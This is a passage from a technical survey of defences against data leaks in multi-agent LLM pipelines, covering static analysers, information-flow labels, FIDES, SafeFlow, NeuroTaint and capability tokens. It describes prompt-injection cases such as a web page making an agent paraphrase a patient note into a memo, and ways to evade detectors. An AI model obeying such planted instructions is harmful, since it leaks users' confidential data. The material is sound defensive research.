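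Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, measured how much the framework rules contribute. Their analyser looks for agents that can keep calling models, tools or each other without limit. It reported 74 cases across 6,549 code repositories, and they confirmed 68. When they turned off the framework rules, the analyser missed seven of the 68 and its false reports rose from 6 to 215. Unlike an Android analyser, which needs such rules for only one operating system, an agent analyser needs them for every framework, and its developers have to update them as the frameworks change.

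AgentFlow leaves out finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. Their users can define subagents in configuration and text files, and an analyser needs separate rules to read these files.

### Other analysers for agent programs

Several other tools recover parts of the map.

*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, treats a language model's output as the source. Its analyser uses a list of 97 common interfaces for calling a model and 236 sensitive operations, such as running a command or querying a database, and traces output from the interfaces to the operations. A language model then helps to remove paths where the prompt is fixed or the program checks the output properly. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 of 4,772 repositories, and developers have confirmed seven vulnerabilities. It covers the last part of a leak, from an agent's output to the operation that does the damage. According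 to Wang and colleagues, it doesn't directly analyse programs defined through agent frameworks, so it leaves out links such as handoffs.

In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) check configuration files as well as code. Their tool flags exposed passwords, MCP servers with overly broad access to files, and tools that pass unchecked text to dangerous operations. Its high scores come from a small test set they compiled themselves. It doesn't follow data from one function to another, so it can warn about the Mailer's tool without finding the route data takes to reach it.

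*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, an analyser that works backwards from each sensitive operation, looking for the input that can influence it and for any safeguard on the way. It found 23,866 such operations in 67 repositories in under an hour, and traced an input for 41% of them. The share was 84% for writing files but only 11% for calls to external tools and 2% for controlling a browser. The low share for external tools leaves a serious gap in a map of agents, because many of their channels run through these tools. The analyser also recovered no information about the permissions each operation runs under, which an analyst needs to compute an effective capability set.

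Cui separately reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from these programs. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was still under review. The other 20 could not be classed as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or the conditions of use, so even a working path to a powerful operation may be harmless.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for pairs of tools where one's output can supply the other's input. The four test agents had 233 functions in total, which makes about 13,700 ordered pairs within the same agent, but only 720 of these were real links. AgentRaft first discards pairs whose data types can't fit, then uses a language model to judge from the descriptions whether the remaining connections make sense. For example, the output of "read email" may have the right type for "read file", but an email's text isn't normally a file name.

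The second filter is risky for security because an attacker's instruction can make an agent copy an email's text into any field that accepts text, whether or not the connection makes sense. AgentRaft's recall therefore applies to ordinary use. A map used to compute the closure should keep the pairs that only the language model rejected.

Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, come closest to a complete map of a multi-agent system. Their analyser parses programs built with CrewAI or LangGraph. It collects definitions, then works out which agents, tools and memory operations they refer to. A language model uses this structure to list possible paths from sensitive data to an output. Other components repair the program and attack the repaired version. When the researchers removed the analyser and applied the repairs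 everywhere, attacks succeeded more often in all five test applications. The analyser evidently finds useful targets, but this comparison doesn't show how many paths it misses.

| Analyser | Test | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintP2X | 35 known vulnerabilities | Found 27 (77% recall) | Links defined through agent frameworks |
| Agent Audit | 42 flaws in 22 samples | Found 40 with 6 false alarms (95% recall, 87% precision) | Data passing between functions |
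| AgentSecGraph | 67 repositories | Traced an input for 41% of operations; no precision or recall | Permissions, and many data flows beyond the local code |
| AgentRaft | 720 links between tools | Found 653 with 42 false links (91% recall, 94% precision) | Implicit dependencies and unusual data formats |
| Hardening analyser | Five applications | No precision or recall for the analyser | Altered messages between agents that keep the expected format |

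The percentages aren't comparable because each test counts something different. Agent Audit's test counts flaws, which may be as small as a single exposed password, while AgentRaft's test counts each link separately.

### When a model chooses the recipient

App X's code determines where the device ID goes, but the code of an agent pipeline may determine only which destinations the model can choose from. There are three main possibilities for a message from the Orchestrator.

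| What the program contains | What an analyser can recover |
|---|---|
| An instruction that always sends the message to the Mailer | The actual recipient |
| A list of agents from which the model chooses | Every possible recipient, but not the one the model will choose |
| A messaging tool with a free text field for the recipient's name | Only that the message may go to any agent the framework can reach |

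Wang and colleagues' example belongs in the second row. The code doesn't show whether the research agent will search the web or hand over the conversation, or whether the operations agent will then send an email. AgentFlow includes every transfer the program permits, as the closure requires.

Tool-call arguments present the same difficulty. An Android analyser may find that an app sends messages to only two phone numbers, but if the Mailer's model writes the address, an analyser has to assume that an email can go anywhere. Value inference still works for anything that ordinary code sets. Cui compares three tools that run a command. One passes on the agent's input, another replaces it with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted commands. An analyser that follows the values can tell them apart.

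A developer can therefore make a pipeline easier to analyse. If the Mailer's tool takes a customer number and the program looks up the address, the recipient must be in the customer database, though the model can still choose the wrong customer.

Running the agents can show which possible links they use. AgentRaft turns each path on its map into a user request meant to trigger it, and 2,207 of 2,370 requests triggered the intended path. With 150 requests, it covered 98.7% of the paths known to expose too much data, while 300 requests written without the map covered less than 20%. However, if a request fails to trigger a path, a different wording might succeed.

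### How text passes through a prompt

Even when an analyser knows which agent receives a message, it can't read in the code what the agent's model will do with it. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write a call to a model as

$$o = M(T[p_1, \dots, p_n])$$

The program puts the values $p_1$ to $p_n$ into a prompt template $T$, and the model $M$ returns the output $o$. A taint tracker must determine which values can influence $o$. The PRISM method first grades how much of a value survives in $o$.

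| Level | What happens to the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Its wording survives | "GDP of France" appears in the answer |
| 3 | Its meaning survives in other words | "Fix the login bug" becomes "resolve the authentication issue" |
| 2 | The model condenses it | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| 1 | Only a signal remains | A product review becomes the score 4 |
| 0 | Nothing visible remains | The output shows no trace of a system prompt |

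PRISM also considers whether the output is ordinary language, structured data or something a computer can run. A command that prints a password file can expose its contents if a program runs it, while a sentence about the file is harmless to display. Using these two scales and a review of real examples, PRISM defines 25 labels, such as "translation", "binary decision" and "code snippet". A value can have several labels.

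Four labels form the blocked set $\mathcal{N}$: the model ignored the value, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. If $\mathcal{L}(p)$ is the set of labels for the value $p$, then

$$\text{reach}(p) \iff \mathcal{L}(p) \not\subseteq \mathcal{N}$$

The analyser treats a value as influencing the output if even one label falls outside the blocked set. Three language models labelled 8,119 pairs of values and outputs from real programs, and a label counted if at least two models agreed on it. Only 7% of the pairs were completely blocked, so assuming that every value influences the model's output is usually right for this step.

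The researchers then tested 353 combinations of a value and a dangerous operation. Human reviewers had judged that in 110 of them, an attacker who controlled the value could influence the operation. The ranges below cover four language models.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every value reaches the operation | 31% | 100% |
| Ask a language model to judge the whole path | 58–70% | 39–68% |
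| PRISM | 70–74% | 88–94% |

PRISM splits the problem in two. The labels settle whether a value gets through the prompt, and a language model then reads the code to judge whether the output can reach the operation. With so few values blocked, the labels alone could hardly have raised precision from 31% to over 70%, so most of that gain probably comes from reading the code. (The paper's error count doesn't match its own table. It mentions 17 missed cases and 17 false ones, but the best result in the table implies about 7 and 39.)

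The labels have a more basic limitation for security because they describe what the model did when the researchers filled each template with a plausible value. An attacker would choose a value to change what the model does. For example, a product review normally becomes a score, but a review that contains an instruction might become a command. The test gives some evidence of this risk, since the reviewers judged that an attacker could still influence the operation in four of the 30 combinations labeled "ignored". Some of the 30 may have had other labels too.

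PRISM did better on six real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, correctly classifying the code before and after each repair. Still, an analyst who needs an upper bound shouldn't remove a link because harmless text didn't affect a model's output. The labels are more useful for deciding which links to inspect first. In the test, values that led to shell commands or program code reached a dangerous operation over 85% of the time, compared with 15% for values that the model only sorted into a category.

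### Tools and agents without available code

A pipeline that uses MCP may get its list of tools only when it connects to a server. Its code then contains the server's address but not the tools. Agent Audit can connect to a running server, list its tools and examine their descriptions without calling any of them. It checks for hidden instructions and for tool names that resemble those on another server, and a separate rule detects changes from an earlier version. These checks don't show what a tool does.

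An analyst with the server's code can learn more. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents a static analyser for MCP servers that follows data both into a tool and back to the model. The program in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) lists a server's risky abilities before a company starts using the server, and can also check them by running the server in a sandbox.

An analyst may have only the description and replies of another company's agent. The safe assumption is that this agent can pass on everything it receives and return any text. Suppose the customer-service company lets its Orchestrator exchange messages with an outside translation agent. In the closure, the outside agent counts as steered from the start and can send data out. It receives the customer's file from the Orchestrator in round 2, so the leak occurs in round 3, even if the company removes the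 Mailer.

Hou and colleagues' analyser marks a target it can't identify as "unresolved" and draws no definite link to it. That is sensible for a tool that reports individual faults, because guessed links would cause false reports. But a map used to compute the closure should link the sender to every agent that could receive the message when the recipient is unresolved.

### Which Android steps work for agents?

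Component discovery generalizes well to programs that use a known framework. It works less well when developers write their own orchestration code, and it can't list subagents whose roles an orchestrator defines during a task.

Link matching also works for agents when the program names the permitted recipients. When a model selects a tool or agent by its description, the analyser has no fixed rule like the one for an Android filter, so it has to link the sender to every candidate the software allows.

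Value inference carries over least, because a model writes many of the values. An analyser can recover any limits the code places on them, such as a fixed address or a list of permitted commands, but without such limits a value could be anything.

Candidate filtering is less urgent for agents, since one company's pipeline has far fewer members than an app store, but it needs more care. On Android, an analyst can discard a pair of apps if neither can send data out. A language model's classification of two tools as unrelated is much weaker evidence. A ranking like PRIMO's can help a developer decide what to check first, but the closure should still include the unlikely links.

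Missing links are more serious than false ones, because they can hide a leak. If an analyser finds each link with a probability of 0.91, AgentRaft's recall, and the misses are independent, it recovers all three links of a path with probability

$$0.91^3 \approx 0.75$$

It would then miss part of about one such path in four, although a leak may also have other routes.

A developer can reduce this danger by enforcing the map while the pipeline runs, so that the software delivers messages only along links that the analyser found. If the map is missing a link, messages sent along it fail to arrive, and somebody is likely to notice. Enforcement doesn't cover a shared file that the analyser overlooked, because agents can use it without sending a message.

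## Can data be tracked after a language model has rewritten it?

An analyser that reads code before a pipeline runs has to allow for every path the data could take. The alternative is to mark the data and follow the marks while the pipeline runs. Researchers made this work on Android in 2010, where ordinary code handled the data at every step. But in an agent pipeline, language models reword the data between steps, and nothing in the program links particular words in a model's input to particular words in its output.

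### How TaintDroid follows data through a phone

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) describes a modified version of Android that marks private data at its source and reports when marked data leaves the phone. For instance, data from the location service gets a location mark, and data from the address book gets a contacts mark. The system supports up to 32 kinds of mark, and developers don't have to change their apps.

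At the time, Android ran apps through an interpreter, which the researchers altered so that it updated the marks after each instruction. If $\tau(v)$ is the set of marks on a variable $v$, the main rules are

$$v := 5 \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(v) = \emptyset, \qquad v := u \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(v) = \tau(u), \qquad v := u + w \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(v) = \tau(u) \cup \tau(w)$$

A constant has no marks, a copy has the marks of the original, and a sum has the marks of both its parts. The marks therefore survive when the app converts the data into another format. Four apps sent the user's location to an advertising service in binary form, so searching the network traffic for coordinates would have missed it.

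To save time and memory, TaintDroid is less precise outside an app's ordinary variables.

| Place | What carries the marks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Array (a list of values) | The whole array | One marked item marks every item read from it |
| Message between apps | The whole message | The recipient's copy of every value gets all the marks |
| File | The whole file | Everything an app reads from it gets all the marks |

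These rules let TaintDroid follow data from one app to another. If the colluding contacts and weather apps pass the address book through a file, the file's mark stays with the data, and TaintDroid reports the transmission.

TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy test by 14%, used 4.4% more memory, and slowed an exchange of messages between apps by 27%. In a longer journal paper, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) measured a 32% slowdown on a later Android version that compiled frequently used code. They also found that message exchanges were 35–230% slower than on ordinary Android with a single set of marks per message, and 50–475% slower with marks on individual bytes.

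In the 2010 study, TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions of private data by 30 popular apps. Thirty-seven of the transmissions were clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings, but 15 of the apps sent users' locations to advertising servers. Marking private data shows when it leaves the phone, but a person still has to judge whether it should have been sent.

TaintDroid misses implicit flows, in which data affects what a program does without being copied. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives the example

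$$\text{if } a = 0 \text{ then } b := 0$$

If $b$ was 1 beforehand, anyone who reads it afterwards learns whether $a$ was zero, even when the condition is false and the program does nothing. But $b$ has no marks because it only ever received constants. A malicious app can leak a whole phone number this way, one bit at a time. Enck and colleagues accepted this gap because tracking every implicit flow would mark far too much data and cause many false alerts.

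Coarse marks caused a similar problem with the IMSI, a number that identifies a mobile subscriber. Its first digits give the country and network, and Android uses those codes in many other messages. Because each message had only one set of marks, the IMSI mark spread to unrelated data until it was useless, and the researchers turned it off for their study.

### How labels combine

A confidentiality label records who may learn a piece of data. An integrity label records who may have influenced it. Denning's model gives a general rule for combining labels. Let $\lambda(a)$ be the label of $a$, let $\rightarrow$ mean "may flow to", and let $\sqcup$, called the join, give the label of data derived from two inputs. If a program computes $b$ from $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the flow is secure only if

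$$\lambda(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(a_n) \rightarrow \lambda(b)$$

The join of two inputs' labels is the least restrictive label to which both inputs may flow. For example, a report based on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. Labels ordered in this way form a lattice.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies information-flow labels to AI agents. Each label can take one of two values or name a set of people.

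| Label | Two values | Sets of people | Join of two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Public, secret | Permitted readers | People in both sets |
| Integrity | Trusted, untrusted | Possible writers | People in either set |

If a label has only two possible values, one secret input makes the result secret, and one untrusted input makes it untrusted. If a label is a set of permitted readers, the result keeps only the readers that all the inputs share. For example, if staff and Anna may read one file and staff and Ben may read another, only staff may read a summary of both.

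### What a model does to the marks

A language model is also a program that adds and multiplies numbers, so TaintDroid's rules could apply inside it, but every output would then carry the marks of every input. The model calculates each word from its whole context, and the rule for sums gives a result the marks of every number added.

Looking for copied words doesn't work either. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a web page instructs a research agent to reword a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and include it in a memo. The memo discloses the diagnosis and treatment without repeating the note's wording. OMNI-LEAK succeeded partly because a weak model paraphrased the planted instruction.

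A model can also use a text only to make a decision. In another of Cai, Wen and colleagues' examples, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to send all findings to a certain server before running any code. The agent then calls a tool that sends data out instead of the code-running tool it would normally have called. This is an implicit flow, and it occurs at nearly every step when an agent decides what to do next based on what it has read.

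The safe rule is to give a model's output the labels of everything in its context. For a context with messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and an output $o$,

$$\lambda(o) = \lambda(m_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(m_n)$$

Costa and colleagues use this rule, and Denning had already described programs whose label depends on everything they have accessed. Xu and colleagues found that most values in a prompt do influence the output, so the rule is less wasteful than it sounds.

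Costa and colleagues also describe a more permissive method by Siddiqui and colleagues. It identifies the messages that influenced a response and has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new response therefore needs only those messages' labels, although the choice of messages may reveal a little about the others.

### How soon the Orchestrator carries every label

Suppose that in the customer-service pipeline, the company's instructions are trusted and public, customers' emails are untrusted, and the database is secret. Anna emails to ask about her account.

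| What enters the Orchestrator's context | Integrity of the context | Confidentiality of the context |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions | Trusted | Public |
| The Reader's report on Anna's email | **Untrusted** | Public |
| Anna's file from the Records agent | Untrusted | **Secret** |

After two replies, the Orchestrator carries both restrictive labels, and so does everything it writes to the Mailer. Costa and colleagues propose two policies for tool calls. The first requires a trusted context for any action with consequences, and the second allows data to go only to people permitted to read it. Under the first policy, the Mailer can't send anything once the Orchestrator has read one email, so the pipeline is safe but can't answer customers.

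Sets of readers help with the second policy, because Anna may receive her own file. But if the Orchestrator handles Ben's question in the same context, only staff may read what it writes next, so it can't answer either customer. The company can avoid this by starting a fresh context for each customer. A fresh context doesn't solve the integrity problem, because Anna's own email is untrusted.

The labels "untrusted" and "secret" correspond to "steered" and "knows the secret" in the closure calculation, but the closure covers every possible run, while labels describe the current one. If the Orchestrator prepares monthly statements without reading any mail, its context stays trusted, and the Mailer can send each customer their own statement.

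### Hiding data from the model that plans

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the planning model's context clean by hiding data from it. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents. For example, a user might ask for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague:

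1. The planning model calls the mail tool, and FIDES stores the emails in a variable.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize that variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable.

An instruction planted in the emails can't change the tool or the recipient, because the planning model never reads it. It can still affect the second model, for example by making it return an empty summary. The policy in this example lets untrusted text appear in the body of a message but not determine the recipient.

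Sometimes the next step depends on what the data contains. If the user wants a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting, the planning model has to learn whether anyone has. FIDES lets it put a question to the second model and restrict the answer to yes or no. The software enforces this with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing anything outside a set format. FIDES then adds the type of the answer to its label, in the order

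$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{fixed list of options} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

A policy can allow a calendar entry after a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted emails but forbid it after free text from the same emails.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also keeps untrusted data away from the planning model. The plan therefore can't adapt to anything unexpected in an email. Even a correct plan can run on false data, as in Ji and colleagues' attack with the forged ID. FIDES has the same weakness wherever its policy accepts an untrusted value. A policy that required trusted values would block both the attack and the homeowner's legitimate request, because the real ID also arrived in a message.

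### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. In May 2025, Costa and colleagues reported results for 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, using GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of tasks solved when there was no attack.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
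| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| Variables that no model can read, with policy checks | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks reached 50%, so hiding data recovered only a small part of the loss. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES had a success rate 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent with checks. Both models are long out of date, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

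A better model still can't complete every task. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted, and the labels alone can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

The zeros mean that no attack broke the policies. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers excluded cases where the software had blocked the call, where the policy allowed the action, or where the attack changed only some text. A user could still object to some of these results.

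The AgentDojo test also left out constrained answers, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most of its tasks. But in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depended on the data, and constrained answers should help most with such tasks. The test therefore doesn't show how much usefulness they restore.

### Looking for influence after the run

Context labels show what might have influenced an action. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (April 2026), tries to find out what did. It examines the log after a run, so it can help an investigator but can't stop a leak. For each sensitive action, it compares the action's content with earlier untrusted text in four ways:

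1. It checks for a unique code that it had added to the untrusted text.
2. It looks for matching sequences of characters.
3. It compares the meanings of the two texts, using numerical representations called embeddings.
4. It compares the action with separate fragments of the untrusted text, in case a short instruction was buried in a long page.

If all four fail, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way if the untrusted text had been neutral. It also saves its marks with the data the agent stores, so it can connect a document from one session to a report written days later.

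Cai, Wen and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influenced the sensitive action in half of the scenarios. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| System | Flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES version | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

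The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence. A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would score 0.667, well above the FIDES version's score. The FIDES version evidently didn't apply Costa and colleagues' full rule, which treats every action a model chooses after reading untrusted text as untrusted. It missed 23 of the 40 cases in which such text affected only the agent's choice of action, and it flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks.

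NeuroTaint's score may be too high. Its normal threshold for similar meaning was 0.60, but the paper mentions a much stricter 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If the harmless scenarios used the stricter threshold, NeuroTaint's settings depended partly on the right answers. It also raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output merely covered the same topic as the untrusted text. Its strongest result was on flows between sessions or agents, where it found 28 of 30 and the FIDES version found five.

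Apart from the unique code, NeuroTaint relies on similarity thresholds and a model's estimate of what would have happened. An attacker could word a text to stay below the thresholds, so data could leak without NeuroTaint reporting it.

### Carrying labels from agent to agent

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, July 2026) addresses harmful tasks that an orchestrator has split into harmless-looking parts. In the paper's example, a user asks a system to read a file with login details, extract an access token and email it out. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the token, and a third prepares the email. SafeFlow uses seven labels for sensitive sources, dangerous actions and attempts to change the system's instructions.

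| Step | What performs it |
|---|---|
| Label the user's request | Word patterns, tool information and a language model |
| Split the task into parts | A language model |
| Copy the labels to every later message, rewrite and summary | Fixed code |
| Describe what each agent is doing, based on earlier steps | A language model |
| Hold back dangerous actions, check the whole path, then release or block them | Fixed code |

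SafeFlow copies the data's label to a summary without checking whether the summary still contains the secret, so paraphrasing can't remove the label. It allows a dangerous action only if the task requires the action, the target is authorized, and no rule forbids the path that led to the action.

Across 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the rate of successful attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. When SafeFlow copied only three of the seven labels between agents, the attack rate rose to 22.8%, so copying the other four prevented some attacks. These results aren't comparable with those of FIDES because the tasks and attacks differ and SafeFlow wasn't part of the AgentDojo test.

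The fixed code always makes the same decision from the same labels, plan and descriptions, but language models help produce all three. If the model doesn't detect a request for login details, there may be no label to copy. Attacks designed to hide the evidence succeeded about 23% of the time. Retrieved text containing a false claim of authorization, aimed at SafeFlow's own model, raised the attack rate to 15.4%.

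TaintDroid's marks don't depend on this kind of judgement, because it marks everything from the location service as location data. A developer can do the same in a pipeline by having ordinary software label everything from the customer database as secret and everything from the inbox as untrusted.

### What carries over from phones

Ordinary software can label an agent's data at its source, in messages and in files, and TaintDroid needed only four extra bytes per message to do so. Agents lose the precision that TaintDroid had inside an app, where it could keep a labelled variable separate from an unlabelled one. A model's context behaves like a single TaintDroid message, with one set of labels for everything in it. The uncontrolled spread of labels that Enck and colleagues saw with the IMSI is therefore normal in a pipeline.

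They recommended marking smaller units in such cases. The nearest equivalent for agents is a smaller context. A subagent that starts fresh and handles one customer's file carries only that file's labels, whereas an agent that inherits its parent's conversation also takes on all of its labels. But the benefit disappears when the subagent reports back in free text, because its labels are then added to the Orchestrator's.

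### Does a narrow reply restore what free text loses?

Suppose the Reader may return only a customer number and one of four words: "invoice", "refund", "address" or "other". Ordinary software rejects anything else. The Orchestrator never sees the stranger's wording, and an instruction to send a file to a certain address doesn't fit into the reply. If each reply has $k$ possible values, then $n$ replies can carry at most

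$$n \log_2 k$$

bits of information. The choice among four words carries two bits. A developer can also test what the pipeline does after each of the four, which is impossible with free text.

The reply is still untrusted, because the stranger influences which word the Reader picks. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if it decides whether the company pays a refund, though Costa and colleagues reasonably consider such an answer unlikely to carry a prompt injection. The customer number is riskier. A stranger could give someone else's number, much as Hardy's user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, so the software has to check that the sender's email address belongs to that account.

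Narrow replies slow the theft of secrets but don't prevent it. A 16-digit card number has $10^{16}$ possible values, so 54 yes-or-no answers are enough to transmit any of them. A developer who lets such answers leave the company has to limit their number as well as their type. FIDES has a related gap: it blocks forbidden direct flows, but an observer can still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

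Some details, such as the text of a complaint, don't fit into a fixed list. The pipeline can store the text in a variable and pass it to a human employee without showing it to the Orchestrator. But if the Mailer's model reads the variable, any instruction in it reaches an agent that can send email. The company could instead have an ordinary program insert the text into a message sent only to a fixed internal address.

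## Which rules keep combined permissions within limits?

The pipeline's software can use labels to detect that a stranger influenced a request, but it still needs a rule for what the Mailer may do next. Android researchers proposed three such rules in 2011, and designers of agent systems now face the same choices.

### Three defences for phones

Felt and colleagues' defence, IPC Inspection, is named after inter-process communication, the exchange of messages between running programs. When an app receives a request from an app with fewer permissions, the operating system reduces the recipient's permissions. If a request passes along a chain of apps $a_0, \dots, a_n$, the last one can use only

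$$P(a_0) \cap P(a_1) \cap \dots \cap P(a_n)$$

An app without permission to send text messages therefore can't get another app to send one for it. The rule works even if the other app's developer never thought about security. It stopped all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had built against Android's system apps.

Felt and colleagues expected most apps to need few changes, but some would have to request more permissions. An app that only asks another app to send a text would need permission to send texts itself, and could then send them without the other app. IPC Inspection also doesn't protect private data that an app obtains for its own purposes and later shares. Felt and colleagues left that problem to other defences.

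In *QUIRE*, Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues (2011) attached the chain of callers to each request, so that the receiving app or internet server could examine the chain before acting. This is more flexible, since an app can still choose to serve a caller that has few permissions. But it depends on developers, who had to pass the chain on explicitly in the prototype. It also doesn't address collusion, as Bugiel, Davi and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *XManDroid*, since a colluding app has no reason to refuse its partner's request.

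XManDroid, a research system for Android, records the installed apps and the links between them. When Android is about to allow a message, XManDroid checks whether the new link would break a policy for the whole phone. Such a policy could forbid any path from an app that records sound to an app with internet access. The check took 13.13 milliseconds on average for a new request and 0.11 milliseconds for one that XManDroid had already assessed. XManDroid detected every attack in its developers' test suite that used Android's own messages, including a version of Soundcomber.

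XManDroid can raise false alarms because many harmless apps share components such as the contacts database. It also misses apps that communicate through files or network sockets, which the Linux kernel controls. In *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012), the same group concluded that a phone needs protection both in the kernel and in the layer that delivers messages.

None of the three systems became part of standard Android. Android later adopted SELinux, which Bugiel and colleagues had suggested for the channels that XManDroid misses. SELinux is a set of fixed access rules in the kernel and doesn't follow a request from app to app.

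### Intersection in the customer-service pipeline

If the company applied IPC Inspection's formula literally, the pipeline would stop working. The Orchestrator can only exchange messages, so the Mailer could never send an email at the Orchestrator's request. A more practical version leaves out the Orchestrator and intersects the Mailer's permissions with those of the person behind the request.

| What leads to the email | Permissions of the person behind it | May the Mailer send it? |
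|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for a letter to a customer | May send company mail | Yes |
| A stranger's email asks for a customer's file | None | No |
| Anna's email asks about her own account | None | No |
| An employee asks for a reply to a stranger's email | The employee's, or none if the stranger's text counts | Depends on the rule |

The rule stops the confused-deputy attack in the second row. It also blocks the legitimate task in the third row, although the company can fix this by giving customers a narrow permission of their own. For example, Anna might be allowed to have information about her account sent only to her registered address.

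The last row is harder because the employee delegated the reply, but a stranger supplied some of the text that shapes it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a delegation graph, which records who gave permission to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where information came from. If the rule follows only delegation, a planted instruction can run with the employee's permissions, but if it also counts provenance, the employee can't use the pipeline to answer outside mail.

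Intersection alone doesn't protect data an agent has already read. Suppose the Records agent fetches Anna's file for an employee, and the Orchestrator then reads a stranger's email in the same context. The rule can block access to the database, but the Orchestrator already has the file and can repeat it to any agent it is allowed to message. If that agent can still request web pages, it can leak the file by including its contents in a URL.

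### Tokens that can only become narrower

The mail server at the end of a chain needs a way to check these limits without trusting the agents that pass them on. Attenuated tokens provide one. A macaroon, for example, is a token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, but from which nobody can remove them. The issuer has a secret key $K$ and computes

$$s_0 = H(K, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = H(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

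Here $\text{id}$ identifies the token, $c_i$ is the $i$th condition, and $H$ is a keyed function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Each holder passes on all the conditions but only the latest signature, $s_i$. To remove the last condition, a recipient would need $s_{i-1}$, which it can't calculate from $s_i$.

For instance, the company's software might issue the Orchestrator a token for sending customer mail. The Orchestrator adds "only to Anna's registered address" and "one message", and gives the result to the Mailer. When the Mailer presents the token, the mail server

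1. recomputes the signatures from $K$ and compares the last one with the token's;
2. checks every condition against the actual email; and
3. checks that the token is still valid and, if it is bound to one agent, that the Mailer is that agent.

Without the binding in the third step, anyone who steals the token can use it. The Orchestrator is a language model and may omit the conditions or add the wrong ones, so the company's software should add any condition that matters for security.

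OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, takes a different approach called token exchange, in which an agent sends its token to an authorization server and receives a new one for the next step. The new token can contain a nested list of everyone who has acted so far, such as the Mailer acting for the Orchestrator acting for an employee. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, notes that recording this chain doesn't narrow permissions. Under the standard, the receiving service bases its decision on the current actor and treats earlier ones as information only. The authorization server therefore has to calculate any intersection of permissions before it issues the token.

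A token can also omit a restriction that the user set. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a token for "send mail", the mail server will verify the token correctly and still deliver the summary if the agent addresses it to Bob.

### Two systems that issue such tokens

*Delegation Without Trust* presents a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. At each step of a delegation, the broker issues a short-lived token with narrower permissions, which only the agent that received it can use. The researchers examine how much an agent could do if an attacker completely controlled its model.

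In a simulation of 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could take all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad token. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average. This follows almost directly from the design, because the subagents' tasks had the same average size. The more useful finding is that the number doesn't increase as the environment grows.

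The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. But an attacker who could present both a victim's identity and its token got through, as the researchers had expected. They tested the broker without a live model or a real agent framework. They also work for a company that sells a related product.

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, issues a token for each tool call. The agent states a purpose, and the software checks this against a policy, together with the origin of sensitive arguments. A payment recipient's account number, for instance, must appear in a trusted source and not only in an email. If an agent delegates a token, the child's token must satisfy

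$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

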